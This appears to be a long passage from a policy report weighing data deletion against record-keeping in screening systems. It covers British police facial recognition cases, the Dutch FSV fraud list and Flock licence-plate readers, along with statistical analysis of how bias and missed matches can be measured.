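Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said he was within about ten feet of the South Wales force's camera van on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017. He said he was also at a protest outside a defence exhibition in the city the following March, where the force was using the cameras again. *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (Haddon-Cave and Swift, 2019) records that the force could no longer check whether CCTV had captured his image on either day or whether the software had processed his face. If the software had processed it, the system would have deleted his data at once as a non-match.

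The case went ahead because the force accepted his account "for pragmatic reasons" and did not dispute his right to sue. Both sides wanted early guidance from the court. A less cooperative force could have told him to prove that the cameras had scanned him, which he could not have done. Deletion can therefore prevent the people best placed to object to a system from challenging it.

But keeping the data needed to answer Bridges would have meant a searchable record of every face that passed the van, which is far more intrusive than the scan he was complaining about. Courts could instead presume that anyone who can show they were within range of a working camera was scanned. That would require only a record of where the camera pointed and when it was on. The police did keep records about the deployment as a whole. The judgment reports that the December watchlist contained 919 people, and that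 2 of the 10 possible matches that day were wrong.

### The Dutch fraud blacklist

Most people on the Dutch tax authority's fraud list did not know it existed, whereas Bridges knew about the cameras, and many of them had more to lose than Bridges did. From 2012 to February 2020, the authority recorded suspicions in a system called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). According to *Vormgeven aan schadebeleid*, a study of how to compensate the people listed, they could face extra checks or lose a payment plan or a benefit. Two news organisations, Trouw and RTL Nieuws, exposed the list in early 2020.

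The authority switched the system off because it violated European data protection law. Belastingdienst's letter to the people affected, *Uw gegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening*, explains that too many staff had access to the data and that the authority had kept it too long, which makes the case a strong example for supporters of deletion.

Yet almost everything the state then did to put things right depended on the data. The authority had to tell people that they had been on the list and why, and it eventually wrote to more than 270,000 of them, according to Belastingdienst's *Burgers informeren over hun FSV-registratie en de reden daarvan*. The finance ministry told parliament in *Uitwerking beleid tegemoetkoming FSV* (2022) that it planned payments for those who had actually suffered wrongful or harmful effects. Investigators also checked whether staff had passed information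 to other organisations. Belastingdienst's *Rapportage Meldpunt FSV-Gegevensdeling* (2024) reports that emails had disclosed information involving 510 people, and that nobody could completely rule out other disclosures.

If the authority had erased the list the day it switched the system off, it would have ended the unlawful storage but probably left most of those people unable to find out they had been on it. In such a case, it is better to stop staff from using the list at once and keep a locked copy for people handling claims until the claims are over. This ends the excessive access and limits how long the list is stored.

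A record does not help people challenge a decision if they cannot see it. In Van Dijk and Van Rij (2022), *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, a Dutch member of parliament asked the government about reports that the tax authority was formally refusing people's requests for their FSV data, relying on exceptions in the same data protection law. Similarly, EFF's guide to requesting American police records about Draft One warns that obtaining them is in many cases impossible. A duty to keep a record therefore needs to come with a right of access, or the record will mainly serve the organisation that made the decision.

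### The record as a surveillance archive

The obvious objection is that a record complete enough for all three people would also be very useful for surveillance. Even if transcripts, drafts and scores were kept with the best intentions, they could end up being used that way, as Britain's custody photographs were.

Supporters of keeping the data concede much of this. The California committee itself pointed out that body cameras, which police had adopted for accountability, had increasingly become surveillance tools. It had no evidence that anyone was using report-writing software this way, but it still added limits on what suppliers could do with the data. EFF, which campaigns against police surveillance, supported the bill with those limits. The final law lets a supplier use police data only for the agency's purposes or under a court order. It also allows access for troubleshooting, reducing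 bias, improving accuracy and refining the system. That provision is looser than the committee's text and could cover quite a lot.

They have conceded less about how long drafts are kept. California requires agencies to keep a draft as long as the official report, which may be many years, and Axon's software can make the period longer. A department can set Axon's evidence system to delete drafts along with the recordings they came from, but it can never delete a draft that has no linked recording. In one of Axon's two records products, expunging a report also deletes its drafts. In the other, departments cannot expunge reports, so the drafts stay indefinitely. Anyone who defends keeping drafts as a protection for the accused should want an end to this indefinite retention.

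A person who was wrongly flagged needs only the record of their own case, and an investigator can often work from a few days of detailed logs if someone preserves them quickly. An auditor's needs are much harder to meet, because a fair comparison between groups may require data about thousands of people who never triggered an alert.

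## The case for keeping records of the screeners but not of the screened

Many of the questions auditors and investigators ask are about the people who run a screening system: who chose the watchlist, what threshold they set, and what officers did after a wrong match. They can answer these without a picture of a passer-by. Supporters of the third position would therefore have organisations delete subject data quickly and keep system and operator records for years.

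Supporters of keeping records only of the screeners think this removes most of the conflict between the duty to delete and the duty to keep, because the two duties would apply to records about different people. An officer who searches a police system is using a public power at work and can expect a supervisor to check, whereas a passer-by has no say in whether a camera scans her. There are also far fewer operator records, because most scans never lead an officer to act.

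European law already requires some of these records. Under the EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, police must log each time someone consults, changes, discloses or erases personal data in an automated system. The log of a consultation must make it possible to establish the reason, the date and time and, as far as possible, who consulted the data. The police may use the logs only for a few purposes, such as checking that the access was lawful. In the UK, the Data Protection Act 2018 also requires police to log when someone consulted a record and, as far as possible, who it was.

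### One face-matching deployment, item by item

The written policy of British Transport Police comes close to this position. The table shows what the force deletes and keeps after a deployment.

| Item | When the force deletes the personal data | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Non-match | Template at once, camera footage within 31 days | Nothing about the person |
| False alert | Within 24 hours, unless a complaint needs it | A count, by perceived age range, sex and race |
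| True alert | Within 24 hours, unless an investigation needs it | The same count, and the results of any stops |
| Watchlist | Within 24 hours | Statistics on its composition, without names |
| Threshold | Contains none | Not on the list of what the register must contain |
| Operator actions | Kept under national rules on police information | A log of every action, and the names and ranks of those in command |

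Suppose the software mistakes a man for someone on the watchlist, and officers stop him. If he complains the same day, the force can keep both images. If he waits three days, the alert will be gone, but the footage may survive for another four weeks. An investigator could use the footage and the original watchlist photograph to rerun the comparison, provided she knew which software version and threshold the force had used. After a month, she would have only the log of what the officers did and a figure for false alerts in the register.

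It is therefore surprising that the list omits the threshold and the number of faces scanned, though the force's operational log may contain both. The UK government's procedures for immigration officers require both figures. They also call for the number of people officers approached without an alert, and for anonymised demographic data on false alerts to check for bias. A force that combined the two documents would have good system records without keeping anyone's facial data.

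Police forces don't always keep the records they should. The ICO audited five forces that use facial recognition and found inconsistent compliance (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*). The ICO told the forces to record more clearly what personal information they use, where it comes from and whom they share it with. Compliance was better for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches of stored images. Local Government Lawyer reports that the forces accepted all 107 of the ICO's recommendations at least in part.

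The government's plans of November 2026 would put more pressure on forces to comply. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a single oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The announcement says this body could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology, and that the government would consult it on a statutory code of practice. The announcement sets no retention periods and lists no records that forces must keep.

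Those details could matter more than the injunction, since a watchdog can't inspect a log that nobody was required to write. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but said oversight must include powers of audit and inspection. He also asked how much the government would put in the Act and how much in the code, and whether the new body would have enough resources. At recent live deployments, he had seen differences in practice between forces.

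### American number-plate readers

Automated number-plate readers in the United States are the biggest practical test of the third position. A reader photographs every passing vehicle, reads the plate and compares it with a hotlist, which might include stolen cars or the cars of missing people. A police face-matching system would then delete the non-matches, but plate-reader systems commonly keep them so that an officer can find out later where a car has been.

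Retention periods determine whether police can look back through license plate scans. In New Hampshire, supporters of a bill to allow plate readers argued that police would keep scans for just three minutes, according to Vermont Public's *No License Plate Readers In New Hampshire, Lawmakers Rule* (2014). Three minutes is long enough to check a plate against a hotlist but too short for later searches. The state House rejected the bill anyway and voted 214 to 135 not to revisit the issue that year. The state later allowed police to use the readers under conditions, including a ban on photographing a vehicle's occupants. These rules are due to lapse on 1 January 2027, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated*. A bill to keep them was proposed in the State of New Hampshire's *An Act relative to the use of number plate scanning devices* (2026).

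Flock Safety, the company at the centre of the American dispute, has more than 120,000 plate readers, and thousands of police agencies can search one another's scans. Its default retention period was 30 days until August 2026, when its chief executive, Garrett Langley, cut it to seven. Langley (2026) reports in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that more than 90% of searches made without a full plate number happen within a week. But existing customers keep their current retention periods, and any customer can choose a different one.

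The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) recommends a retention period of 48 hours for license plate data. Under that rule, a camera that reads a hypothetical 10,000 plates a day would have about 20,000 reads stored at any time.

| Retention period | Scans on file from one camera |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | About 20 |
| 48 hours | 20,000 |
| 7 days | 70,000 |
| 30 days | 300,000 |

Flock is also introducing an "Evidence Mode", which lets detectives preserve scans for an active investigation beyond the seven-day default. The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026) calls the shorter default a possible step in the right direction but warns that much depends on how Evidence Mode works. It does little harm if it preserves only the scans that police judge to be evidence, but if it preserves everything a search covers, a single nationwide search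 could keep an enormous number of scans from expiring.

On paper, at least, Flock took the third position. It would delete its scans of cars after a month but keep the logs of officers' searches. In June 2025 Langley said that each search, with the officer's reason for it, would stay permanently in the audit trail of every agency whose cameras it covered.

### What reporters found in the logs

The logs soon embarrassed many of the police forces that used them. Every agency covered by a search gets an entry in its log, so one small city's log contains searches by police all over the country. Researchers obtained the log from Danville, Illinois, through a public records request and gave it to reporters. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* describes more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal authorities or with a possible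 immigration focus. Officers had typed reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE WARRANT". ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, had no contract with Flock at the time.

Search records also showed that a Texas officer had searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had self-administered an abortion, according to 404 Media's *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network*. Police in Berkeley, California, audited their system in July 2025 and found that outside agencies had searched the city's data using the terms "ICE" and "CBP" (Customs and Border Protection), according to the City of Berkeley (2026). A month later, an audit by the Illinois Secretary of State found that Flock had broken state law by giving CBP access to Illinois data.

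Reporters and auditors could find all this without seeing where any car had been. This is the best evidence for the third position, because a log of the scans would have added little to their findings and put drivers at risk.

But the discoveries depended on officers giving honest reasons. Flock introduced a tool to block searches for forbidden purposes, but officers found that it would accept "investigation" or even "hehehe", the ACLU reports. In December 2025 the company made officers choose an offence type from a menu, according to Colwell's *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*. This makes the logs tidier, but an officer with something to hide can choose a false category as easily as type a false reason. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be as Vague as Permissible* reports that a police intelligence centre near Houston advised officers to give vague reasons in case the public obtained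 the logs. Publishing a log can therefore make later entries less informative.

### A log of searches is also a list of suspects

An operator log can reveal a lot about the person the operator searched for. A number plate listed beside the words "drug trafficking" is damaging to the car's owner even if the suspicion was wrong. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* describes how a handful of police departments released logs without removing the plates, which exposed millions of people and many active investigations. Officers also enter personal details in the wrong fields. One pasted the entire record of a fatal hit-and-run, including the defendant's name and date of birth, into the case number field.

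In December 2025 Flock removed officers' names, the plates they searched for, vehicle descriptions and free-text reasons from its network logs, which show an agency the searches that outsiders have made of its cameras. In *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, van Pelt (2025) quotes an email in which the company said it made the change to protect active investigations and officers' safety. Van Pelt, who writes for a campaign site that collects the logs, calls the removal a breach of the promise of a permanent record. Flock had a real problem to solve, but it could have masked the plates in public releases and still let police agencies see them.

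The change affected some kinds of oversight much more than others. As of mid-2026, the network log still listed the agency, the time, the number of cameras, a reason and a case number, according to HaveIBeenFlocked's *How to Request Audit Logs*. 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reports that a January log held by a university in Indiana included 38 searches by Florida's wildlife police with "immigration" as the reason. Reporters can therefore still find searches made for a purpose a city has forbidden, if the officer enters that purpose as the reason.

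Stalking is now much harder to find. If an officer looks up his former partner's plate 400 times, a neighbouring agency sees 400 entries with nothing to connect them. HaveIBeenFlocked's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* argues that neither other departments nor victims can now spot the pattern. An agency that suspects something has to send the officer's department the log entry's number, which works only if that department wants to help. The remaining entries may not be permanent either. HaveIBeenFlocked's *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same* reports that a reader who compared successive downloads of the public logs noticed entries changing more than they should.

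Flock could replace each plate and each officer's name with a code that always stays the same. An outsider could then see that one officer had searched for one car 400 times without learning who either of them was. The codes would have to depend on a secret key, because otherwise a computer could work through all of the roughly 78 billion possible seven-character plates and match each one to its code. But a woman who feared that an officer was following her couldn't look up her own plate without the key, so someone independent would have to hold it and check for her.

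### Reading the logs

Somebody also has to read the logs to catch misuse. In August 2026 the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees, four of them officers, after accusing them of searching for friends and family and of letting an outside officer use the city's cameras. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that the department learned of the misuse through Flock's audit function. In Florida, police arrested a deputy for allegedly searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. Newspaper reporters had noticed unusual patterns in his department's audit data, according to *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), which lists more than 100 incidents involving plate readers and is compiled by the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm.

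Flock's Audit Assistance tool, launched in April 2026, flags odd behaviour, such as an officer searching for the same plate under several case numbers, for a supervisor to review (Kantra, 2026, *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras*). About a third of customers had adopted the tool by August, and Flock will require all its police customers to use it by the end of 2026. It will also suspend a flagged user's access until an administrator has investigated.

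This tool automatically screens the screeners, and it has the same limitation as a face-matching camera. Police know how many officers it has flagged, but not how many it has missed. The ACLU says nobody can tell whether it catches 95% of violators or 5%, and wants an independent evaluation. An evaluator could plant fake misuse in the system and count how much the tool finds, much as police send volunteers past a camera to measure its miss rate.

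From the end of 2026, officers will also have to enter a case code before each search, except in emergencies, which the system will flag for review. A code is better than a typed reason because a supervisor can check whether the case exists and relates to the car. The ACLU is sceptical because officers easily got round the earlier rules. The check also needs enough staff. The Institute for Justice (2026) says its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, showed that audit records are of little use when too few people review them.

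Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the institute, objects more basically that police still decide for themselves whom to search for. He wants judges to decide, by issuing warrants. A log can help punish an officer who has tracked his former partner, and the prospect of punishment may deter others, but the officer is punished only after he has learned where she has been. The case for warrants is strongest when data is kept for a long time, because a search can then reconstruct weeks of someone's movements. With a three-minute limit, there would be almost nothing to search.

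### Errors that only the deleted data would show

Operator records are good evidence of misuse but often poor evidence of mistakes by the software. Langley says people report fewer than 9 errors for every million alerts Flock sends. This counts only reported errors. An officer who sees that an alert is wrong and drives on may not report it, and nobody reports a stolen car that the camera misread and let pass. To estimate the true rate, an auditor would need a sample of the photographs and of what the software read in them.

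She would need the photograph in individual cases too. Police in Lexington, Kentucky, came to an innocent couple's home in the middle of the night with guns drawn, which the Institute for Justice lists as an error. In such a case, the software may have misread a plate, the hotlist may have been out of date, or an officer may have misunderstood the alert. Each cause needs a different remedy, and an entry showing that an officer received an alert at a certain time isn't enough to identify the cause.

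A police force can sometimes delete personal data and still keep the statistics people later ask for, if it compiles them first. In 2024 someone asked the Metropolitan Police for the age, gender and ethnicity of the people on its ten most recent facial recognition watchlists. The force replied that it didn't hold the information because it had deleted the lists within 24 hours. It could have counted the people in each group before deleting the lists and kept the totals, as British Transport Police's policy requires for its own watchlists. But if a researcher later suspects that the software does badly with people wearing glasses, and the force didn't count them before deleting the data, nobody can count them afterward.

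Good records also do not guarantee that the software treats people fairly. Essex Police paused its live facial recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). A perfect log of who authorised each deployment would not have revealed such a problem, though someone might have suspected it from figures on false alerts by group.

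### Keeping a false match to prevent the next one

Deleting a false alert can also hurt the person it was about. If the Metropolitan Police deletes every trace of the alert that wrongly matched Shaun Thompson to his brother, and the brother stays on the watchlist, Thompson could trigger the same alert the next time he walks past a camera. The officers who respond would know nothing about the first stop.

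The force could keep Thompson's template and set the software to ignore him. It would have to hold biometric data on an innocent man indefinitely and load it into the system at every deployment. The software might also mistake his wanted brother for him and ignore the brother. A less intrusive remedy is a note on the brother's police record warning that he has a lookalike. Thompson would still trigger alerts, but an officer who read the note could rule him out faster, perhaps without stopping him, and the police would need to keep only a sentence about him.

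Some people in his position would accept even the stored template to avoid another stop, while others would find it outrageous. A police force could let them choose, but under a 24-hour limit it would have to ask almost at once, probably during the stop. An innocent person has little reason at that point to trust the police with anything more.

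## Whether error and bias can be measured after non-matches are deleted

To find out whether a screening system makes more mistakes with some groups than with others, an auditor needs to know how many people from each group it screened. Deleting the non-matches can leave her with only the alerts. South Wales Police faced this problem in 2020, when judges had to decide whether the force had done enough to find out if its facial recognition software was biased.

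Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires British public bodies to consider how their policies might affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal acknowledged that nobody had produced evidence of bias in the software. But it thought relying on this was a mistake, because the duty exists to stop authorities from overlooking such information. The duty required the force to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, and it had never done so.

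### 290 alerts and an unknown crowd

The force relied on a constable, Dominic Edgell, who had gone through the alerts from about a year of deployments ending in June 2018.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 18 | 84 | 82% |
| Total | 82 | 208 | 72% |

Edgell also reported that 98% of the true alerts and 98.5% of the false ones involved people he classed as "white north European". He concluded that he had seen no bias by sex or ethnicity.

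The judges did not accept this answer. Edgell didn't know the race or sex of everyone else who had passed the cameras, because the system had deleted their data almost at once, and the judges held that nobody could check for bias without that information. They agreed with the force that the information was impossible to obtain because the data had been deleted as a safeguard. But they said the software might still be biased and needed testing.

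The table's last column shows that a larger share of the alerts for women were wrong. It doesn't show an innocent woman's chance of being flagged, which depends on how many women were in the crowd. The figures below combine the real false alerts with invented crowd sizes.

| Crowd | Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 men, 30,000 women | 0.21% | 0.28% |
| 45,000 men, 45,000 women | 0.28% | 0.19% |
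| 30,000 men, 60,000 women | 0.41% | 0.14% |

Women received 84 of the 208 false alerts, or 40%. If they made up more than about 40% of the crowds, as they probably would on an ordinary shopping street, the conclusion reverses, and the software wrongly flagged men at a higher rate than women.

The figures on ethnicity are just as hard to interpret. Only about three of the false alerts involved people who were not white. If the crowd had been 10% non-white, the same false-alert rate for everyone would have produced about 21. Perhaps the crowds were almost entirely white, or the watchlist had few non-white faces for the software to mistake people for. An auditor therefore needs to know the make-up of both the crowd and the watchlist.

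One fault was visible in the alerts even without the deleted data. Many of the false alerts on women came mainly from two people, whom the supplier would call "lambs", with features so generic that the software kept matching others to them. The 84 false alerts on women were therefore not independent mistakes, and removing two pictures from the watchlist might have changed the whole comparison.

### Counting the crowd without storing faces

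Edgell had no headcount by group, and the judges accepted too readily that he couldn't have had one. The force deleted templates immediately but kept its CCTV footage for 31 days, so its staff could have watched part of the footage, counted the men and women, and let the rest expire as usual.

Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, used almost this method to estimate the size of crowds, though not their make-up. His staff at the National Physical Laboratory took one minute from every half-hour of police video, counted the people walking towards the cameras and multiplied by 30. On a day with an estimated 35,000 passers-by over eight hours, this meant counting about 1,170 people. If half of them were women, an estimate of the share of women in the crowd would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, or somewhat more because friends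 and families walk together. This is easily precise enough to tell whether a crowd was more or less than 40% female.

Race is harder to count, because staff would have to judge it by sight and would get some people wrong. It helps if they use the same categories as the officers who record the alerts, since many of the misjudgements will then affect the crowd count and the alert count alike. A program that guessed each passer-by's race would be quicker, but it would analyse every face in a new way and might itself be biased.

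The count also has to be of different people. The South Wales system could scan 50 faces a second, but the judges noted that these were not necessarily 50 different people. Published totals can also be unreliable. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) reports 2,586,230 faces and four false alerts for 76 deployments in Essex. The Essex Police web page gives the same numbers of deployments and false alerts but only "more than 108,000" faces. The smaller total is almost certainly a mistake, since 16 deployments listed on the same page add up to about 281,000 faces. Using it would change the false alert rate from 1 in 647,000 to 1 in 27,000.

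Edgell's problem arose more recently in London. The Metropolitan Police recorded ten false facial recognition alerts between September 2024 and September 2025, eight of which involved Black people. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether that is right depends on the racial makeup of the crowd. If a fifth of the crowd was Black and everyone was equally likely to trigger a false alert, the chance of eight or more Black people among ten false alerts would be about 1 in 13,000. If 40% was Black, it would be about 1 in 80. Chance becomes a plausible explanation by the usual 5% standard only when the Black share of the crowd approaches half. This test is rough, because a single "lamb" could account for several alerts, and an excess could come from the watchlist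 rather than the software. Still, the force would need a count of the crowd by race to defend its conclusion, and it could have made one from footage it already had.

### Wanted people who set off no alert

A count of the people scanned helps measure only false alerts. When the software fails to recognise a wanted person, the system treats that person as a non-match and deletes their template along with those of all the other non-matches.

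Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. It arises when doctors follow up mainly the patients who test positive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people take a screening test, 100 test positive, and further examination confirms that 80 of them are ill. If the doctors examine nobody else, the test seems to have caught every known case. If they also examine a random 90 of the 900 who tested negative and find 2 who are ill, then there are probably about 20 ill people among all the negatives, because the doctors examined one in ten. The test therefore caught about 80 of 100 ill people. Someone who forgot to scale up the 2 would calculate 80 out of 82 and conclude that the test caught about 98% of them.

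Police check their alerts on the street but never check the people who set off no alert. POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 (99.5%) were correct. That is impressive, but it doesn't measure what share of wanted people the software found.

The Essex figures show how much this leaves open. The force counted 350 positive alerts in its 76 deployments. If the software recognises 89% of the wanted people who pass, then about 390 passed and it missed about 40. If it recognises 51%, then about 690 passed and it missed about 340. The deployment record would be the same either way. (Both percentages come from real tests of this software.)

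British Transport Police's trial at London stations is an even starker case. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the cameras scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced no correct alerts and one false alert. There may have been nobody on the watchlist among those faces, or the cameras may have missed dozens of people who were on it. The false alert rate would be excellent in either case, at about 1 in 330,000.

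### Sampling the people the system let pass

The doctors' remedy was to check a random sample of the negatives. A police force could in principle keep a random sample of non-matches, but it would learn almost nothing from it. Suppose a million people pass and the software misses 30 wanted people among them. A sample of 10,000 would contain 0.3 misses on average, and about three times in four it would contain none. An auditor who found none could conclude only that there were probably fewer than 300 misses in the million. To expect ten misses in her sample, she would need about 333,000 faces, and keeping a third of all faces would largely defeat the purpose of deletion.

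She would also have to identify these people. With a watchlist of 17,000, she would have to compare every stored face with 17,000 pictures or trust a second program to do it. Mansfield had saved footage of an estimated 132,000 passers-by but still disregarded every match between the crowd and his test watchlist, because nobody knew which were correct. This seriously weakens the case for keeping non-matches to measure misses.

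A sample that kept only the near misses, the faces that scored just under the threshold, would probably leave out most of the software's failures, including the worst. In the National Physical Laboratory's 2026 test of Corsight, the software Essex uses, lowering the threshold from 55 to 45 raised the share of volunteers it recognised from 89.3% to 93.8%, so about four in ten of the misses scored between those two settings. The rest scored lower still, or the software never got a usable view of the face.

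Sampling works much better in hiring, because wrongful rejections may be common and a person can recognise one by reading the application. Suppose 20% of the applications the software rejects should have gone through. A random sample of 400 rejected applications would contain about 80 of these, and the employer could estimate the rate to within about 4 percentage points. One recruiter could read the sample in a week or so, ideally without seeing the software's scores. Comparing 200 men with 200 women would be less precise, with a margin of about 8 points on the difference, but could still reveal a large bias.

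An employer who deletes rejected applications straight away can no longer check a random sample of them, which is an easy and informative test. A police force would learn very little from a random sample of its non-matches, so it loses little of this kind of evidence by deleting them.

### Planting people whose identity is known

Because wanted people are rare and unidentified, testers use volunteers on a special watchlist instead. If the software recognises 180 of 200 volunteers, the measured detection rate is 90%, and the true rate is probably between about 86% and 94%. The random sample needed data on hundreds of thousands of people who had not agreed to take part, but this test needs data only on the 200 volunteers.

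Comparisons between groups need more volunteers. With 40 people in a group, the margin of error is about 9 points, so a real difference of 5 points between two groups would easily go unnoticed.

Sending the same person past the camera again adds less information than sending someone new, because a person whose glasses catch the light may be missed every time. Most of the roughly 400 volunteers in the laboratory's tests walked past ten times each. In 2026 the laboratory therefore calculated a rate for each person and averaged those rates, which gave 89.3% with a margin of just under 2 points. Treating the 4,000 or so walks as independent would have roughly halved the margin and overstated the certainty of the result.

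False alerts are so rare that even 4,000 walks might not produce one with an ordinary watchlist. Mansfield therefore searched for each volunteer in about 178,000 custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and White people. This produced 12 false alerts. Dividing by 17.8 gave an expected rate of about 1 in 6,000 for a watchlist of 10,000. The method doesn't use passers-by's data, but it does use photographs of about 116,000 people from the Metropolitan Police's custody files.

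### What the laboratory found

Mansfield tested software from the Japanese company NEC, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. In the summer of 2022, his volunteers, who were acting extras and police cadets aged 12 to 76, walked past the cameras at five real deployments in London and Cardiff, and his team later ran the software on the recordings. At a threshold of 0.60, it recognised 89% of the volunteers, compared with about 72% for earlier versions.

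The rate was 91% for Asian women and 83% for Black women. Mansfield reported that the difference between Black women and everyone else was not statistically significant, with p = 0.051 against the conventional cut-off of 0.05. A gap of about 7 points with a p-value this close to the cut-off is weak evidence of bias, but it is not evidence of equal treatment.

The 12 false alerts at that threshold fell on seven people, four Asian and three Black, although White volunteers made 45% of the walks. Mansfield found no significant imbalance here either. If everyone ran the same risk, the chance that none of the seven would be White is about 1.5%, while the chance that at least one group would be missing is about 22%. Which figure is more relevant depends on what one suspected beforehand. Critics had long suspected that White people in particular were less likely to be falsely flagged, so the 1.5%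 figure is hard to dismiss.

At thresholds of 0.58 and below, more people had false alerts, and the excess of false alerts among Black volunteers became statistically significant. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that Mansfield told a parliamentary committee about this bias and said he didn't believe the police used such low thresholds. Anyone can check this against a list of deployments if the police record the threshold each time.

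For its test of Corsight, the laboratory reused the 2022 recordings with a watchlist of 180,000.

| Threshold | Volunteers recognised | False alerts | False alert rate, Black women | False alert rate, White volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 5.02% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 2.67% | 0.00% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 0.83% | 0.00% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 0.33% | 0.00% |

The laboratory considers the software equitable at 55, the setting Essex uses, because the differences between groups there are not statistically significant. But only three people had a false alert at 55, too few to reveal a difference. The differences are significant at 50 and below, and Black women have the highest rate of false alerts at every setting in the table. The pattern probably continues at 55, where the test was too small to confirm it.

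The laboratory also counts software as "equitable" when error rates differ between groups, if it considers the risk of a false alert too small to matter. At a threshold of 50, with a more realistic watchlist of 18,000, the expected false alert rate for Black women is about 1 in 375, which fails the College of Policing's suggested limit of 1 in 1,000. With a watchlist of 1,800, the rate is about 1 in 3,700, and the laboratory counts the same software at the same setting as equitable, although the gap between the groups is just as wide in proportion. That is reasonable for a single walk past a police van, but at the lower rate a Black woman who passed a permanent camera every day could expect a false alert about once in ten years on average. In practice, most would have none and a few would have many.

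### Two tests of the same software

Essex Police also commissioned a test from the University of Cambridge, and the results were very different. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that 188 actors walked past the force's vans during real deployments in Chelmsford. The software recognised only 50.7% of those on the watchlist at a threshold of 55, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

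The system recognised men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than others. False alerts were very rare, but four of the six people misidentified were Black, in a sample that was about a quarter Black. The researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this. By a simple calculation, if everyone in the sample were equally likely to be misidentified, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time.

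Sampling error can't explain a gap between 89% and 51%, so the conditions must have mattered. The laboratory's watchlist pictures were sharp, well lit and taken the same day. All five deployments took place in bright sunshine, and the testers told the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached. Real watchlists contain custody photographs that, as Jennings acknowledges, may be several years old.

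*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* offers a reason to expect bias to change with the conditions too.

That 2025 experiment, which used synthetic faces, found that blur, turned heads and low resolution all made recognition worse, by different amounts for different races and sexes. A system that recognizes all groups equally well in good pictures may therefore not do so in bad ones.

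The laboratory's own recognition rates varied with the test conditions. In the 2023 report, the NEC software recognised 91% of volunteers when 70 or fewer people a minute were walking towards the camera, and 85% when it was busier. On the most crowded day, the rate for volunteers under 170 cm was 77%, presumably because taller people hid them. The teenage cadets all came on that day, so nobody can fully separate the effects of age, height and crowding. The Corsight results have a similar problem, because more Black volunteers attended on the day with the highest recognition rate. Sending equal numbers from each group on every day would have avoided this.

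The Cambridge figure deserves more weight in judging whether the Essex system finds wanted people in Essex, because it came from the force's own cameras on its own streets. The laboratory's test is better for comparing products under identical conditions. Using paid volunteers probably raised the software's scores in both tests, because volunteers have no reason to hide their faces.

The two tests also support different thresholds. The Cambridge researchers suggested a threshold below 55, which would find more wanted people and might narrow the gap between groups. But in the laboratory's test, lower thresholds brought more false alerts, mostly on Black volunteers. According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force paused deployments, asked its supplier for improvements and consulted Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser. He advised that lowering the threshold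 to 51 would find 1.7% more people, but that this was not necessarily worth a 0.23% rise in false alerts. The force kept the threshold at 55.

Its reasons are less convincing on bias. Essex Police maintain that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification, which is hard to reconcile with four of the six people falsely identified being Black. The force also reviewed its past deployments and found no disparity after an alert, intervention or arrest, but this repeats Edgell's method of looking only at people who triggered an alert. And the force does not routinely record the demographics of its watchlists, so it can't compare them with the demographics of the people it finds.

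Test results for one product don't apply to another, either. Biometric Update reports that Essex had planned to use a threshold of "0.6 or above" to treat groups equally, a figure that came from the laboratory's test of NEC's software, which Essex doesn't use.

The volunteers' data has outlasted several products. In 2025 the National Physical Laboratory used it to test the software that searches the Police National Database and the software chosen for a new national search service. Keeping the data of people who agreed to this is a good substitute for keeping everyone else's, although any peculiarity of these 400 people will recur in every test. The recordings also show the crowds of 2022, who did not agree to this. The police would normally have deleted that footage within 31 days, but the laboratory was still running software on it years later. It holds no identifying data on the crowd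 and discards their matches. Testing in a closed street with only volunteers would have avoided recording the crowd, but the test would have been somewhat less realistic.

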